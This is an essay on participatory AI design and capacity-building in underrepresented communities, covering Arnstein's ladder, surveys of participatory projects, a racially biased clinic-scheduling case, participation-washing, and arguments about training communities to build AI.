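# Participatory AI and Capacity-Building in Underrepresented Communities

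## What participation in AI design means

Participatory AI is an approach to developing artificial intelligence that lets the people a system affects influence decisions about it, rather than only supply data or test the finished product. Those people might be patients whose appointments a program schedules, or speakers of a language it translates. Much of the interest centres on underrepresented communities, which have little presence among the people who build AI, in the data it learns from, or in both. Speakers of low-resource languages, which have little of the digital text or recorded speech that language models learn from, are often missing from both.

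Researchers disagree about what counts as participation. Mushkani's atlas of participatory projects, presented in *Voices in the Loop* (2026), includes only those whose public documents show a mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline workers can influence decisions. It excludes user testing that changes no decision. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes labelling data, rewriting prompts and reporting harms, provided somebody can link the contribution to a change in the system or its governance. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, go further and include the unpaid labour of ordinary web users, such as sorting photographs in the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They do so to expose this labour, much of which happens without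 consent. They also warn against participation-washing, which means calling a project participatory when participants had little or no influence on it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, hold that people cannot participate without knowing it. Mushkani's narrower definition is more useful for questions about control, because under the broadest definition almost everyone with an internet connection already participates in AI without having any say in it.

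### Steps in building a machine learning system

A machine learning system finds statistical patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Its builders choose a problem and what to predict, gather and label data, train and evaluate a model, deploy it, and govern it while it runs. Each step involves decisions, and the people affected by the system could make some of them. A clinic's appointment system is a convenient example because researchers have studied real ones closely.

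When patients miss appointments at a clinic and doctors sit idle, managers may want software that predicts who will not come. Patients may point out that the last bus leaves before the last appointment. If the community has a say at this stage, it can reject AI altogether, which is much harder once the clinic has signed a contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) therefore links participation in city projects to commissioning and procurement, where a public body decides what to buy, as well as to feedback after deployment.

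Next the builders decide what the model will predict, its target variable. Both decisions are part of problem formulation, which means turning a real concern into something a model can predict or produce, including choosing the target, data and measure of success. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" employees. No database records which employees are good, so the employer predicts sales figures instead. Data scientists call such stand-ins proxies, and some are unfair in ways that later tests will not catch. If builders use arrests as a proxy for crime, the model reproduces any racial bias in whom the police arrest, and it still scores well because the test data carry the same labels. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members kept renegotiating the problem,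 rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Builders also choose whom the predictions cover. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a school system that wants to predict who will fail to graduate has to choose between seventh, ninth and eleventh graders.

Staff then gather old records and label each with the right answer, here "came" or "did not come". Patients could decide whether someone who rang to cancel counts as a no-show, whether the clinic may use their postcodes, and who else may see the files. Data sovereignty is a people's authority over the collection, storage and use of data about or from them. Sloane and colleagues single out Indigenous data sovereignty as a promising development.

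In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. Few patients could do this themselves, but patients could say which errors matter most. In evaluation, developers test the model on records not used in training, and patients could choose the measure of performance, such as average accuracy or the longest wait any group faces. At deployment, they could insist on a right to a human scheduler. Afterwards, they could sit on a board that hears complaints and can switch the system off.

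The scheduling research shows how much such choices matter. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. Software predicts each patient's chance of turning up, then gives the least likely patients double-booked slots or the slots right after them. The aim is to minimise a weighted total of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. In the United States, low-income patients miss more appointments and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes, so Black patients get more of the bad slots. Their waits can be 30% longer, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a notice from INFORMS, the association that published the underlying study. The researchers tried four changes.

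| Change to the system | Remaining gap in waits between Black and other patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Drop individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic facts | 10% | 4% |
| New goal: shorten waits for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| New goal: shorten waits for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

The last change worked best, and it did not alter the predictions. More data on Black patients would have done little for them, because the predictions were already accurate and the problem was the goal. The researchers wrote the new goals themselves, but people can debate whose waiting should count without knowing any mathematics.

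Participatory design suits a model built for one purpose. The large general-purpose models behind chatbots get their basic training before anyone knows who will use them or for what, mostly inside companies that answer to no particular community. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imposes a "participatory ceiling", meaning that affected groups cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for almost every use. It proposes moving participation to shared rules and tools for a single field, such as reproductive health, and to particular applications. A clinic that adapts a general-purpose model can give its patients a say in the application, but the company that built the model has already made most of the choices about data and training.

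### Where the idea came from

Participatory design grew out of work in Norway in the early 1970s. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) recounts how Kristen Nygaard, co-developer of the programming language SIMULA, worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union on a national agreement that gave unions rights in the design and deployment of new workplace technology. The project also produced training for workers, according to a Stanford University history. Bauhaus Dessau dates the Swedish and Danish union projects that followed to later in the decade, and the start of UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project on tools for skilled work, to 1980. Ehn, who took part in this work, traces it in *Scandinavian Design* to "the idea of industrial democracy".

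Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, point out that UTOPIA rested on a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so the workers had power that did not depend on their employers' goodwill. American corporations, however, took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and save time and money, whether or not the users benefited, according to Birhane and colleagues.

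Participatory action research has a separate origin in Colombia, where the sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda developed it. The people being studied become co-researchers and help set the questions. It began as a revolt against scholars who took knowledge from poor communities and gave nothing back. Pandey and Saxena criticize computing researchers for citing Scandinavian work and leaving this tradition out.

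Birhane and colleagues also trace an uglier precedent to the British Empire of the 1920s. Under its "Dual Mandate", colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs and customary authority and claimed legitimacy from the appearance of participation. Later, planners in international development used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Sloane and colleagues see a risk that machine learning will repeat this history.

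### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for distinguishing these uses comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the kinds of participation she had seen there and in similar programmes into eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation, where officials put residents on committees to engineer their support, and therapy, where officials treat residents' grievances as faults to cure. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism because residents may hear and speak but officials still decide. Residents begin to share power at the sixth rung, partnership, and hold most of it at the top two, delegated power and citizen control. Participation that redistributes no power, she wrote,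 is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and it lets officials claim that they considered all sides.

Consultation is participation in which people give opinions and someone else decides. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called a meeting about a grant proposal they had already written and asked for a show of hands for or against a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Arnstein also describes a consultation that changed a plan. Planners in Denver wanted to offer consumer education to residents who overpaid at local shops. The residents explained that those shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and although nothing obliged the planners to listen, the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

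In a partnership, the two sides share decisions, including decisions about the problem and about whether to continue. Residents of Philadelphia won a partnership by threatening to protest against the city's grant application. They got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, a contract of more than $20,000 a month to run their own organisation and pay its planners and organisers, and a guarantee that no plan would reach the city council until the city had negotiated with them over their objections. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power significantly, and in all but one of those the pressure to share it came from angry residents.

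Arnstein took the case against community control seriously. Critics said that it fragments public services, costs more, lets local opportunists take advantage just as the old officials did, and may give residents control of an institution without enough money to run it. She replied with the argument of its embittered advocates, that every other remedy had failed. This has some force against the objection about cost, but none against the objection that residents may lack funding.

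Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents on three American public-sector AI deployments. They argue that agencies reduce participation to attendance counts and coded comments, and that these records leave out whatever does not fit, especially demands not to deploy a system. In their view, a law requiring participation will not fix this by itself, because officials have to document their compliance in the same categories.

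### Who speaks for a community

Members of a community do not all hold the same view. Arnstein conceded that neither residents nor officials are "homogeneous blocs". In the Model Cities program, the residents who took part came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was little evidence of what the unemployed or the young wanted. Elections do not settle who speaks for a community either. Daniel Patrick Moynihan held that city councils already represent the community. Adam Walinsky countered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that had only one high school and needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress.

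Participation in AI design is also difficult because a system's users may not be the people it affects. At a clinic, for example, receptionists use the scheduling software, but it affects how long patients wait. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) distinguishes between projects that consult users, those that consult a representative sample of the public, and those that consult the people a system is most likely to harm. She would start with the last group, because a random sample can dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake. At the clinic, this group would be the patients who miss appointments, who are also the hardest to get to a meeting.

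### Four questions and four modes

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions, including participatory action research and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining preferences), to build a framework for AI projects. The framework has four questions: why a project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part and how they take part. The reason for participation may be practical (a better system) or a matter of principle (people should have a say in what affects them). The answer to each question falls into one of four modes: consult, include, collaborate or own. A project can fall under "consult" for one question and "collaborate" for another.

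Suppose a clinic in a poor district wants a scheduling system. If it only *consults* patients, it buys the software first and then sends them a questionnaire about reminders. The aim is to make the service run more smoothly, only the reminders are open to discussion, and only patients who reply take part.

To *include* patients, the clinic might invite a dozen of them for two evenings to weigh three scheduling rules that the developers have drafted. The patients can hear each other's reasons and change their minds, which a questionnaire does not allow. They cannot add a fourth rule, and the manager chooses among the three.

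In a *collaborating* clinic, patients who often miss appointments would work with receptionists and developers over several months to draft rules, perhaps that no patient should be double-booked twice in a row. The clinic would still hold the contract and make the final decisions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), which adapts the scheme, makes the same distinction: collaborators help with the creation but lack equal authority, while owners have authority over the outcome.

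Under *own*, a patients' association would first decide whether missed appointments are the problem. It would choose its members and procedure, and might commission software or spend the money on a minibus instead.

Even then, the association might own little more than the design process. Delgado and colleagues apply the word "ownership" to the design work, whereas community ownership means that the community sets the goal, runs the process, and controls the data and the system. If a hospital keeps the records and a vendor keeps the code, they can undo much of what the patients decided. Partnership also requires more than many collaborations offer, because the patients must share in the decisions to start and stop the project.

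Delgado and colleagues want designers to say in advance how much authority participants will have. They do not think every project should aim at ownership, although most of the 80 papers they examined were near the consulting end. They also reject the idea that a little participation is always better than none, because a token exercise can exploit the people who take part and crowd out a more serious one.

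### Capacity-building and AI literacy

A patients' association that owns the design needs people who can do the work. Capacity-building means developing the skills, equipment, income and institutions that let a community do that work itself. AI literacy is narrower and teaches people to use or judge AI systems. Delgado and colleagues recommend that designers create a broad understanding of what AI can do before participation starts, and one practitioner told them that community members cannot discuss design choices until somebody explains the consequences. This kind of literacy would let a patient ask why she keeps getting the double-booked slot. The association would need an analyst on its payroll, a computer and lawful access to the clinic's records to find the answer itself, and a good deal more to build a different scheduler.

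Arnstein thought partnership works best when the residents' group has an organised base to answer to, money to pay its leaders for their time, and the means to hire and fire its own technicians and lawyers. Most Model Cities agencies never considered training residents, and residents who sat through as many as five meetings a week did not know that they could refuse the help of city technicians they distrusted. *The urban right to AI* similarly argues that participation in AI takes resources and capacity, and that organisations can pick what they like from a community's input while keeping control of the agenda and ownership.

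## How much say participants get in practice

Most projects that researchers describe as participatory stop at consultation. The most detailed evidence comes from Delgado and colleagues, who searched computing and AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They coded 80 papers using their four modes, which range from consulting people to letting them own the process, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

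All 80 projects aimed to improve the experience of using the system and involved participants in decisions about the user interface, such as how the system should explain its outputs. Only eight set out to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight gave them some input into the model itself, such as which facts it should use, what it should optimise, or where to set the threshold for a decision. In the clinic example, nearly all the patients would have discussed the reminder screen, but few would have discussed whose waiting time the software should minimise.

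No project in the sample let participants rule out AI, but the sample would have excluded any team that dropped its AI system after talking to residents, because that team would have had no system to write up. Some people do oppose using AI at all. An interviewee in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) recalled that people fighting poachers rejected it because they had old guns and the poachers had better ones.

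Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and in 47 they based the choice on assumptions about people's backgrounds. Six projects worked through an established relationship with a community, and three involved community members throughout. Sixty-eight projects collected preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role play or storyboards, and 57 of those did so only once. The designers of one social robot interviewed participants but also brainstormed ideas with them and checked the final designs with the community. No team began by discussing with participants how the process should run and what part participants would play.

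### Why researchers settle for less

Few of the 12 interviewees thought this was ideal. One who worked on online platforms described objectives and performance targets that "trickle down" from the top of the organisation, and felt a need to "fight more with management" on participants' behalf. Academics had to publish quickly, find money for students and win tenure, and many of their projects lasted a single semester. One academic had set up a multi-year project hoping that outside funding would come. A researcher in social welfare pointed out that children had a stake in the system but no legal capacity to make decisions about it.

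Participants can share power without making every decision. The Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's account did so through five seats on a committee. One interviewee thought full participation was impossible because participants would have to come to the office and make every decision, and would have no life left. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man.

To save time, many teams used stand-ins for the people affected. They consulted employees from a similar background or had teachers play the part of children, and one team developing a health-counselling bot used actors as patients. Some trained software to vote in participants' place. Others left the conversation to user experience specialists, so the people building the model seldom heard from participants directly, and one researcher "hardly got to talk to them at all."

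### A survey that seems to disagree

Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects looks much more encouraging. The largest group is the 39 community-led projects. Another 26 are co-design projects, 22 involve participatory governance, and only six are public consultations. Mushkani also recorded the stages at which people took part.

| Stage of the work | Projects with participation | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
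| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Participants helped formulate the problem in 65% of the projects in Mushkani's sample, while only 10% of those in Delgado and colleagues' sample aimed to let participants shape the system's purpose. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose projects. Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that used participatory techniques, however little power participants had. Mushkani required documented influence, which excluded many purely consultative projects.

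Mushkani also built on 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton collected for variety in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. They searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish, and stopped when new projects no longer added a new region, theory, method or form of participation. This rule favours unusual projects, such as one run by a community, over more examples of a common type, such as questionnaires about screen layouts. The collection is therefore a good source of examples but a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Mushkani gives the same warning about the atlas.

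Most of the 95 projects called themselves participatory. The atlas relies on public documents, which project staff often write, so residents might describe their influence differently. Mushkani does grade the evidence, giving 98 projects the top grade and 25 the lowest, and marks 24 as candidates for further review.

The stage counts also need careful interpretation because one project can appear in several rows. The rows add up to 333, or about two and a half stages per project. A project in which a workshop adjusted the wording of a problem may count the same as one in which the community chose the problem. Magana Arango and Shilton's collection also includes consultations on national AI policy in Canada and Mexico, where people could discuss problems and rules but had no model to train.

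In a smaller survey, *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 projects, deliberately including those where participation meant labour, such as labelling data. Most participation in their sample took place while teams were developing datasets or after they had deployed the system. Across the three surveys, participation was mainly in the interface in one, the choice of problem in another and the data in the third, and each result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as participation.

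In both of the larger surveys, few projects involved participants in the model itself. Participants had input into it in 10% of Delgado and colleagues' projects, and took part in training in 12% of Mushkani's and in model development in 7%. Because the samples differ so much in other ways, this is the most dependable finding in either survey. Even projects that involve participants in the model do not necessarily teach them to build one. In Project Dorian, one of Magana Arango and Shilton's examples, first responders labelled social media posts about a hurricane and judged in real time how accurately a program sorted them.

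The atlas's high count for governance is harder to accept at face value. *The urban right to AI* concludes from earlier research that most initiatives are short, start after the objectives are set, and rarely give people rights once the system is running, such as the right to audit it or reopen the decision to commission it. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) also finds that most participatory efforts are limited in scope. Mushkani's evidence of governance can include a feedback channel on a city's public register of algorithms, which is useful but gives people far less power than the ability to switch a system off.

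### What community organisations receive

These surveys rely mostly on what project teams wrote about themselves. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, instead interviewed 16 people from non-profits, international bodies and government services that had worked with AI teams on 14 projects. Only two of the projects had reached deployment, although some were still under way. The researchers found the organisations through English-language websites and reports, so the sample probably favours well-publicised, better-funded projects.

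Funders often chose the problem. One organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company's grant programme, and the company chose a model for analysing policy documents over the organisation's own priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student research team. The work led to a publication, but nobody ever used the model.

The organisations contributed data and technical criticism as well as opinions. Staff at a Kenyan non-profit measured grass to produce about a thousand data points for a model of grassland quality, then lost their technical support when the funding ended after a year. A Chilean official became suspicious when a student team reported accuracy above 90%, and warned that the model might be overfitting, or memorising its training examples instead of learning a pattern that holds for new ones. An organisation working on Indigenous languages wanted to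 know how many people in the community used its model, but its university partnership led to publications and no adoption by the community.

The two deployed systems were a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. In both cases the organisation started the project, helped choose the problem and the solution, and received training. The election platform used linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, because the organisation did not want a tool that only highly trained analysts could run.

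Interviewees drew the lesson in the study's title, that AI teams should come to community organisations before they choose a project. The evidence is suggestive but limited. In seven of the 14 projects, the interviewee had started the work on the organisation's behalf. Both successes are in that group, but so are five projects that did not reach deployment, including the Kenyan one, and a project still needs money for maintenance even when the organisation chooses the problem.

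Training may help with that. The staff behind the farmers' chatbot insisted on it, and they could run the system themselves after their university partner left. One case proves little, but the failure they avoided is common. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said non-profits were no longer using the algorithms the researchers had given them. Either the researchers had moved on, or the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete.

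A project can do some good even if its system is never deployed. One non-profit in Kim and colleagues' study chose not to use the algorithm in its daily work but benefited from administrative tasks the research team did along the way. Many of the people Lin and colleagues interviewed valued what they had learned, or the publicity. Some of this praise may be strategic, since a prestigious partner helps an organisation win its next grant.

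### Who gets invited

Recruitment limits participants' influence before anyone meets. In Kim and colleagues' 37 projects, the researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations, and they mainly looked for people who would use the system or supply its data. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold outreach worked less well. One researcher's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and got no collaborations. Another researcher still preferred cold outreach because friends of friends tend to share the same interests.

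People may also refuse because they distrust the institution. A researcher told Kim and colleagues that anyone from a university has to deal with the effects of whatever that university has already done to the community. Working through a trusted local organisation avoids some of this distrust and spares researchers outreach they aren't trained to do. But the organisation has its own priorities and limited staff, and it may not reach the people with the most at stake. One researcher left out a whole group because getting the necessary approvals could have added years to the study. In a study by Delgado and colleagues, an interviewee admitted starting with the people who were easiest to contact and missing those the project was meant to benefit.

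The need for funding makes this worse. Researchers have to find money for their partners as well as for themselves, and according to *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, non-profits often depend on the research team to cover costs beyond the first prototype. A team that recruits participants only after winning a grant has probably already promised the funder to work on a particular problem with a particular method. This may be one reason so few participants in Delgado and colleagues' sample could shape a system's purpose.

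Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships before there is a project to recruit for, for example by volunteering with local groups or attending their events. Senior academics can also maintain long-term partnerships and match students to them. A single successful project brought one interviewee introductions to many other local organisations, and one of those contacts later asked for help. This is much closer to what Lin and colleagues' interviewees wanted, but it takes years that a student or junior researcher may not have.

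### Tracing feedback to decisions

People who take part often cannot find out whether their contributions made any difference. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* examined the public documents of four urban AI projects. Three partly documented how particular contributions led to particular changes, and one did not document this at all. Only one stated how it paid participants. One project had collected more than 42,000 annotations for 16,694 images of public spaces, but residents could not tell from the public record what their annotations had changed. The teams may have kept better records privately.

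The paper proposes a "participation ledger", a shared record that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test of that change. Suppose a resident notices that an image generator keeps drawing public squares without a continuous path for wheelchairs. Staff record the complaint, the terms of consent and payment, and what they did in response. They also write a test, made up of prompts and a guide for scoring the images, and rerun it on every new version. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can ask the organisation to suspend that function until it passes. Contributors can earn credit each time their test detects a fault.

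The repeated test is the most valuable part, because after an ordinary consultation nothing stops the next update from undoing a fix. The ledger still depends on staff to report honestly why they changed something, and a request to suspend a function is binding only if the organisation or its contracts provide for it. No public agency has yet run the system for long. The paper acknowledges that organisations might fill in the fields for show, much as Pandey and Saxena found agencies doing with attendance counts. A detailed record of who complained could also expose those people to retaliation.

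### Participation and scale

Sloane and colleagues see a basic conflict between participation and how software companies make money. Companies profit by selling a product in new settings without a matching rise in costs, but participation has to start again wherever people and circumstances differ. A company may therefore consult people early on and then sell the product in places where nobody had a say. For example, after patients at one clinic have spent months agreeing on fair scheduling rules, the vendor may want to sell the software to 500 other clinics without paying for 500 more rounds of meetings.

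The conflict is sharpest for general-purpose models, which Suresh and colleagues say face a "participatory ceiling". They discuss an experiment by Anthropic, a large AI developer, in which a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic kept principles with broad support and dropped the more divisive ones. Participants had no say in whether to build the model, what other data to train it on or where to use it. The questions were also very abstract. A teacher can say whether she thinks a chatbot should put respect before clarity, but she knows far more about what could go wrong with a tutoring program in her classroom.

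Pressure to involve affected communities is growing, and *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) traces it to academics, civil society and regulators. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young believes that the tension between participation and large-scale deployment can be resolved, because communities direct developers towards real problems. That gives a company a good reason to listen, but not to share control or to pay for listening again in the next town.

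Suresh and colleagues' plan to share the work within a single field is more practical. In one hypothetical example they give, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to adapt a transcription model for medical appointments, and decide which errors to check for. Each clinic and its patients then only have to decide whether to use the tool and what to add for local needs. The patient groups would need money and technical staff, but each clinic would avoid starting afresh, and organisations that patients can influence would control part of the system.

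### Participation-washing and the case for a little participation

Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as unpaid labelling; consultation; and justice, which requires a long relationship that benefits both sides. In participation-washing, an organisation takes credit for justice while offering only work or consultation. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them can ignore what residents say.

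People can supply data without being exploited. Kim and colleagues describe a campaign in which workers pooled data to investigate how an algorithm set their wages. The workers ran the campaign and could use the results. When a company will keep the benefits, Sloane and colleagues recommend asking participants for consent, letting them opt out and paying them. They also want a public database of failed participation projects. It would help correct surveys like those above, which depend on what project teams choose to publish.

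Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended limited participation, saying the alternative was none. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, which was still better than nothing. The researcher who had left out a group because of the approvals told Kim and colleagues that even a small, biased sample of it would have been an improvement. They have a point. Two hours with patients is enough to learn that the last bus leaves before the last appointment, and in Arnstein's Denver example a non-binding consultation changed the plan. Longer projects also take more time from people who may have little to spare.

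But the defence that two hours are better than none depends on everything else staying the same. Delgado and colleagues warn that a token exercise can crowd out a better one. A manager can point to the workshop when residents later object to the system. People who gave up an evening and saw nothing change may refuse the next invitation, even from a team that means to share decisions. None of the studies here compares projects with a little participation to similar projects with none, so they can't show how often this happens.

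The defence works for consultation as a way to gather information, but consultation does not establish consent when people could not refuse the system. A two-hour session is worth holding if the team tells participants beforehand which decisions are still open, pays them, and reports back on what the session changed. If no decision is still open, the team would do better not to hold one.

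## Arguments for and against training communities to build AI

People can have a say in an AI system without being able to build one. Arguments for teaching communities machine learning often conflate three claims: that communities should decide what a system is for and whether to have it, that they should understand how it works, and that they should build it. For example, patients at a clinic that uses scheduling software don't need to know any statistics to decide that it must not double-book anyone twice in a row. They would need to understand something about the software to check that it follows the rule. A few of them would need months or years of training to write a different scheduler, and most patients probably wouldn't want to do that.

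### Knowledge

The simplest argument for training appeals to lived experience, meaning what people know about a problem because they live with it.

1. People who live with a problem know causes that outsiders miss.
2. Builders without that knowledge are likely to solve the wrong problem.
3. Therefore, communities should build their own systems.

The conclusion that communities should be trained to build AI follows only if their members cannot pass on what they know to an outside builder. If they can, they need to help choose the problem, but someone else can write the code.

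A Danish study gives good evidence for the two premises. Naja Holten Møller, one of the researchers, describes it in *Re-humanising automated decision-making* (Ruckenstein, Lomborg and Hansen, 2020). Danish authorities were already experimenting with algorithms that predict an unemployed person's risk of staying out of work. Møller's team observed caseworkers and carried out nine interviews at the job centre of a municipality of about 69,000 people. In three workshops in 2018 and 2019, the team and the caseworkers went through data on 16,000 current and former jobseekers and negotiated what an algorithm should be for.

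Bondre writes in an essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich that the data scientists in the study had expected to profile individuals. The caseworkers thought the real problem lay in contradictions within the organisation. Møller suggests, as one alternative, predicting when the job centre itself is likely to delay a case, so that staff can plan ahead. The researchers also questioned whether a job is always the right goal. Some people at a job centre are ill or have been through a tragedy, and for the most vulnerable a quick answer about time frames may be a better aim, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*.

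Related research suggests why outsiders would miss this. Official records make casework look like one person's decision, but Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) found in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* that caseworkers rely heavily on each other's documentation. Their study drew on a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from various public services and in-depth interviews with five. An earlier study they cite found the information for a single assessment scattered across more than 20 computer systems. *We Would Never Write That Down* describes informal classifications that staff at a Danish job centre use to make unemployed people fit the official categories. A model trained only on the official categories would not learn these informal ones.

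The caseworkers redirected the project without learning to build anything. Much of what they knew was hard to find in the records, but they could explain it in a workshop. This supports letting them decide a project's direction, but it is little evidence that they should build AI themselves. The workshops were for caseworkers, so the study did not test what jobseekers know about unemployment.

*COACT*, a guide by Petti, Claus and colleagues to developing language technology with its users, cites the African mobile money service M-PESA as a success. M-PESA's designers began with workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, and the service later reached 51 million customers. But the workshop participants came from banks, microfinance organisations, charities, regulators and technology suppliers, so the example shows the value of local expertise more clearly than the value of consulting poor customers.

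Lived experience has limits too. A patient knows that she keeps getting double-booked appointments, but she cannot tell from her own visits that Black patients wait longer on average. Finding that out requires everyone's records and someone who can analyse them. If she understands the analysis, she can combine it with what she already knows, such as when the last bus leaves.

### Power

Another argument concerns who sets the agenda:

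1. People who can build AI can choose which systems to build, and can turn down other people's.
2. People who cannot build it have to accept what outsiders offer.
3. Therefore, communities should learn to build.

Both premises wrongly equate skill with authority. Many engineers have little say in what they build, as one of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees complained. The Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's account got their power from committee seats and a budget for hiring planners. Birhane and colleagues describe a participatory approach in Scandinavia that taught workers about new technologies and helped their unions negotiate better with employers. Those workers needed a union's support and an understanding of the technologies, but they did not need to build them.

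A recent project on data licences also shows what people can do with an understanding of copyright and data governance. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each was paid for its time under a contract and put together 400 annotated photographs for training and evaluating AI models. The organisations had reason to worry about sharing these, because people have already used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. After interviews and a webinar on these subjects, the organisations adapted clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences, to set out permitted uses, restrictions on particular sectors and requirements for respectful representation.

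None of this required anyone to train a model. The organisations were still rightly worried about how to monitor and enforce the terms, since a licence does little against a company that ignores it. Engineers might help detect misuse, but the organisations would also need lawyers to enforce the terms.

Being able to build AI gives a community more bargaining power. Patients can more easily reject a bad offer if they can make something better themselves. Technical knowledge also helps people judge others' claims, as it helped the Chilean official who suspected overfitting. Gaining that knowledge takes training, but not necessarily in how to build AI.

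Learning to work with data can also change what a group pays attention to. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) quotes the activist Sarah Hamid on a project of the Carceral Tech Resistance Network, whose members became fixated on filling in blank cells until they asked, "Why are we so obsessed with having a complete spreadsheet?" At a 2022 panel in Seattle, community leaders explained why the city should not trust a gunshot-detection system and its data, but one of them then defended the community's own plan by saying "the data doesn't lie". An activist who wins this year's budget with statistics may find it harder to be heard without them next year. But Hamid's group noticed its fixation within a week, so people can learn to use data without giving up other ways of knowing.

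### Freedom and the PACT framework

The argument from freedom is about what a project lets people do with their lives. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) criticise computer scientists for describing their work as "AI for social good" without agreeing on what the good is. They reject the utilitarian answer, which is to add up everyone's benefits and maximise the total. The total can rise while a minority loses, much as a model can score well on average while failing a small group, as the standard clinic scheduler fails Black patients.

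A utilitarian could reply that an hour's wait is worse for someone who loses wages for it, and include this in the sum. Bondi and colleagues also object that the sum leaves out basic rights and relies on preferences that people may have formed in bad conditions. For example, a patient who has always waited two hours may say she doesn't mind.

They turn instead to the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which inspired the United Nations' Human Development Index. Its basic unit is a "functioning", something a person may value doing or being, such as having work or being healthy. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Suppose two patients miss an appointment, one because she chose to go to a wedding instead and the other because there was no bus. Only the first patient had the capability to attend the appointment. Capabilities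 depend on people's skills and traits, their resources, and their material and social surroundings.

With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI project does social good only if it expands people's capabilities, especially those of the most vulnerable.
2. The people affected should judge which capabilities matter.
3. Therefore, they should help direct the project and judge its results.

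This argument supports letting communities make decisions about AI, but it supports training them to build AI only if technical skill is itself a valuable capability or leads to others. Bondi and colleagues borrow the term "fertile functionings" for functionings that make other functionings more secure. Reading, for example, can help a person find work, meet people and gain some control over her surroundings. Machine learning might do the same for someone who can get a job with it. But a skill is only one part of a capability. A course gives people little new freedom if they have no computer, no lawful access to data and no prospect of a job. Because a capability is an opportunity, the argument supports offering the training without expecting everyone to want it.

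Bondi and colleagues' framework, PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), consists of guiding questions. The researchers avoid yes-or-no questions because a checklist makes approval too easy, and they expect that hardly any project will fully resolve the guiding questions.

Some of the questions concern the partnership, including who belongs to the affected communities and who represents their marginalised members. Bondi and colleagues suggest finding partners through local organisations and joint workshops. Some of these researchers held two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, where health officials, non-profits and others identified needs that AI researchers alone would not have considered. Other questions cover how the work will continue, how the partnership could end, and whether what people receive for their time treats them as partners. The team must also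 consider how it will handle disagreement and what it will do about the concerns people raise.

They distrust simple voting because a majority might approve a polluting factory over the objections of the people who would live next to it. They prefer discussion aimed at an "overlapping consensus", a core of decisions that people with different values can all accept. Their example is vTaiwan, a programme that uses the online platform Pol.is to look for common ground before drafting legislation.

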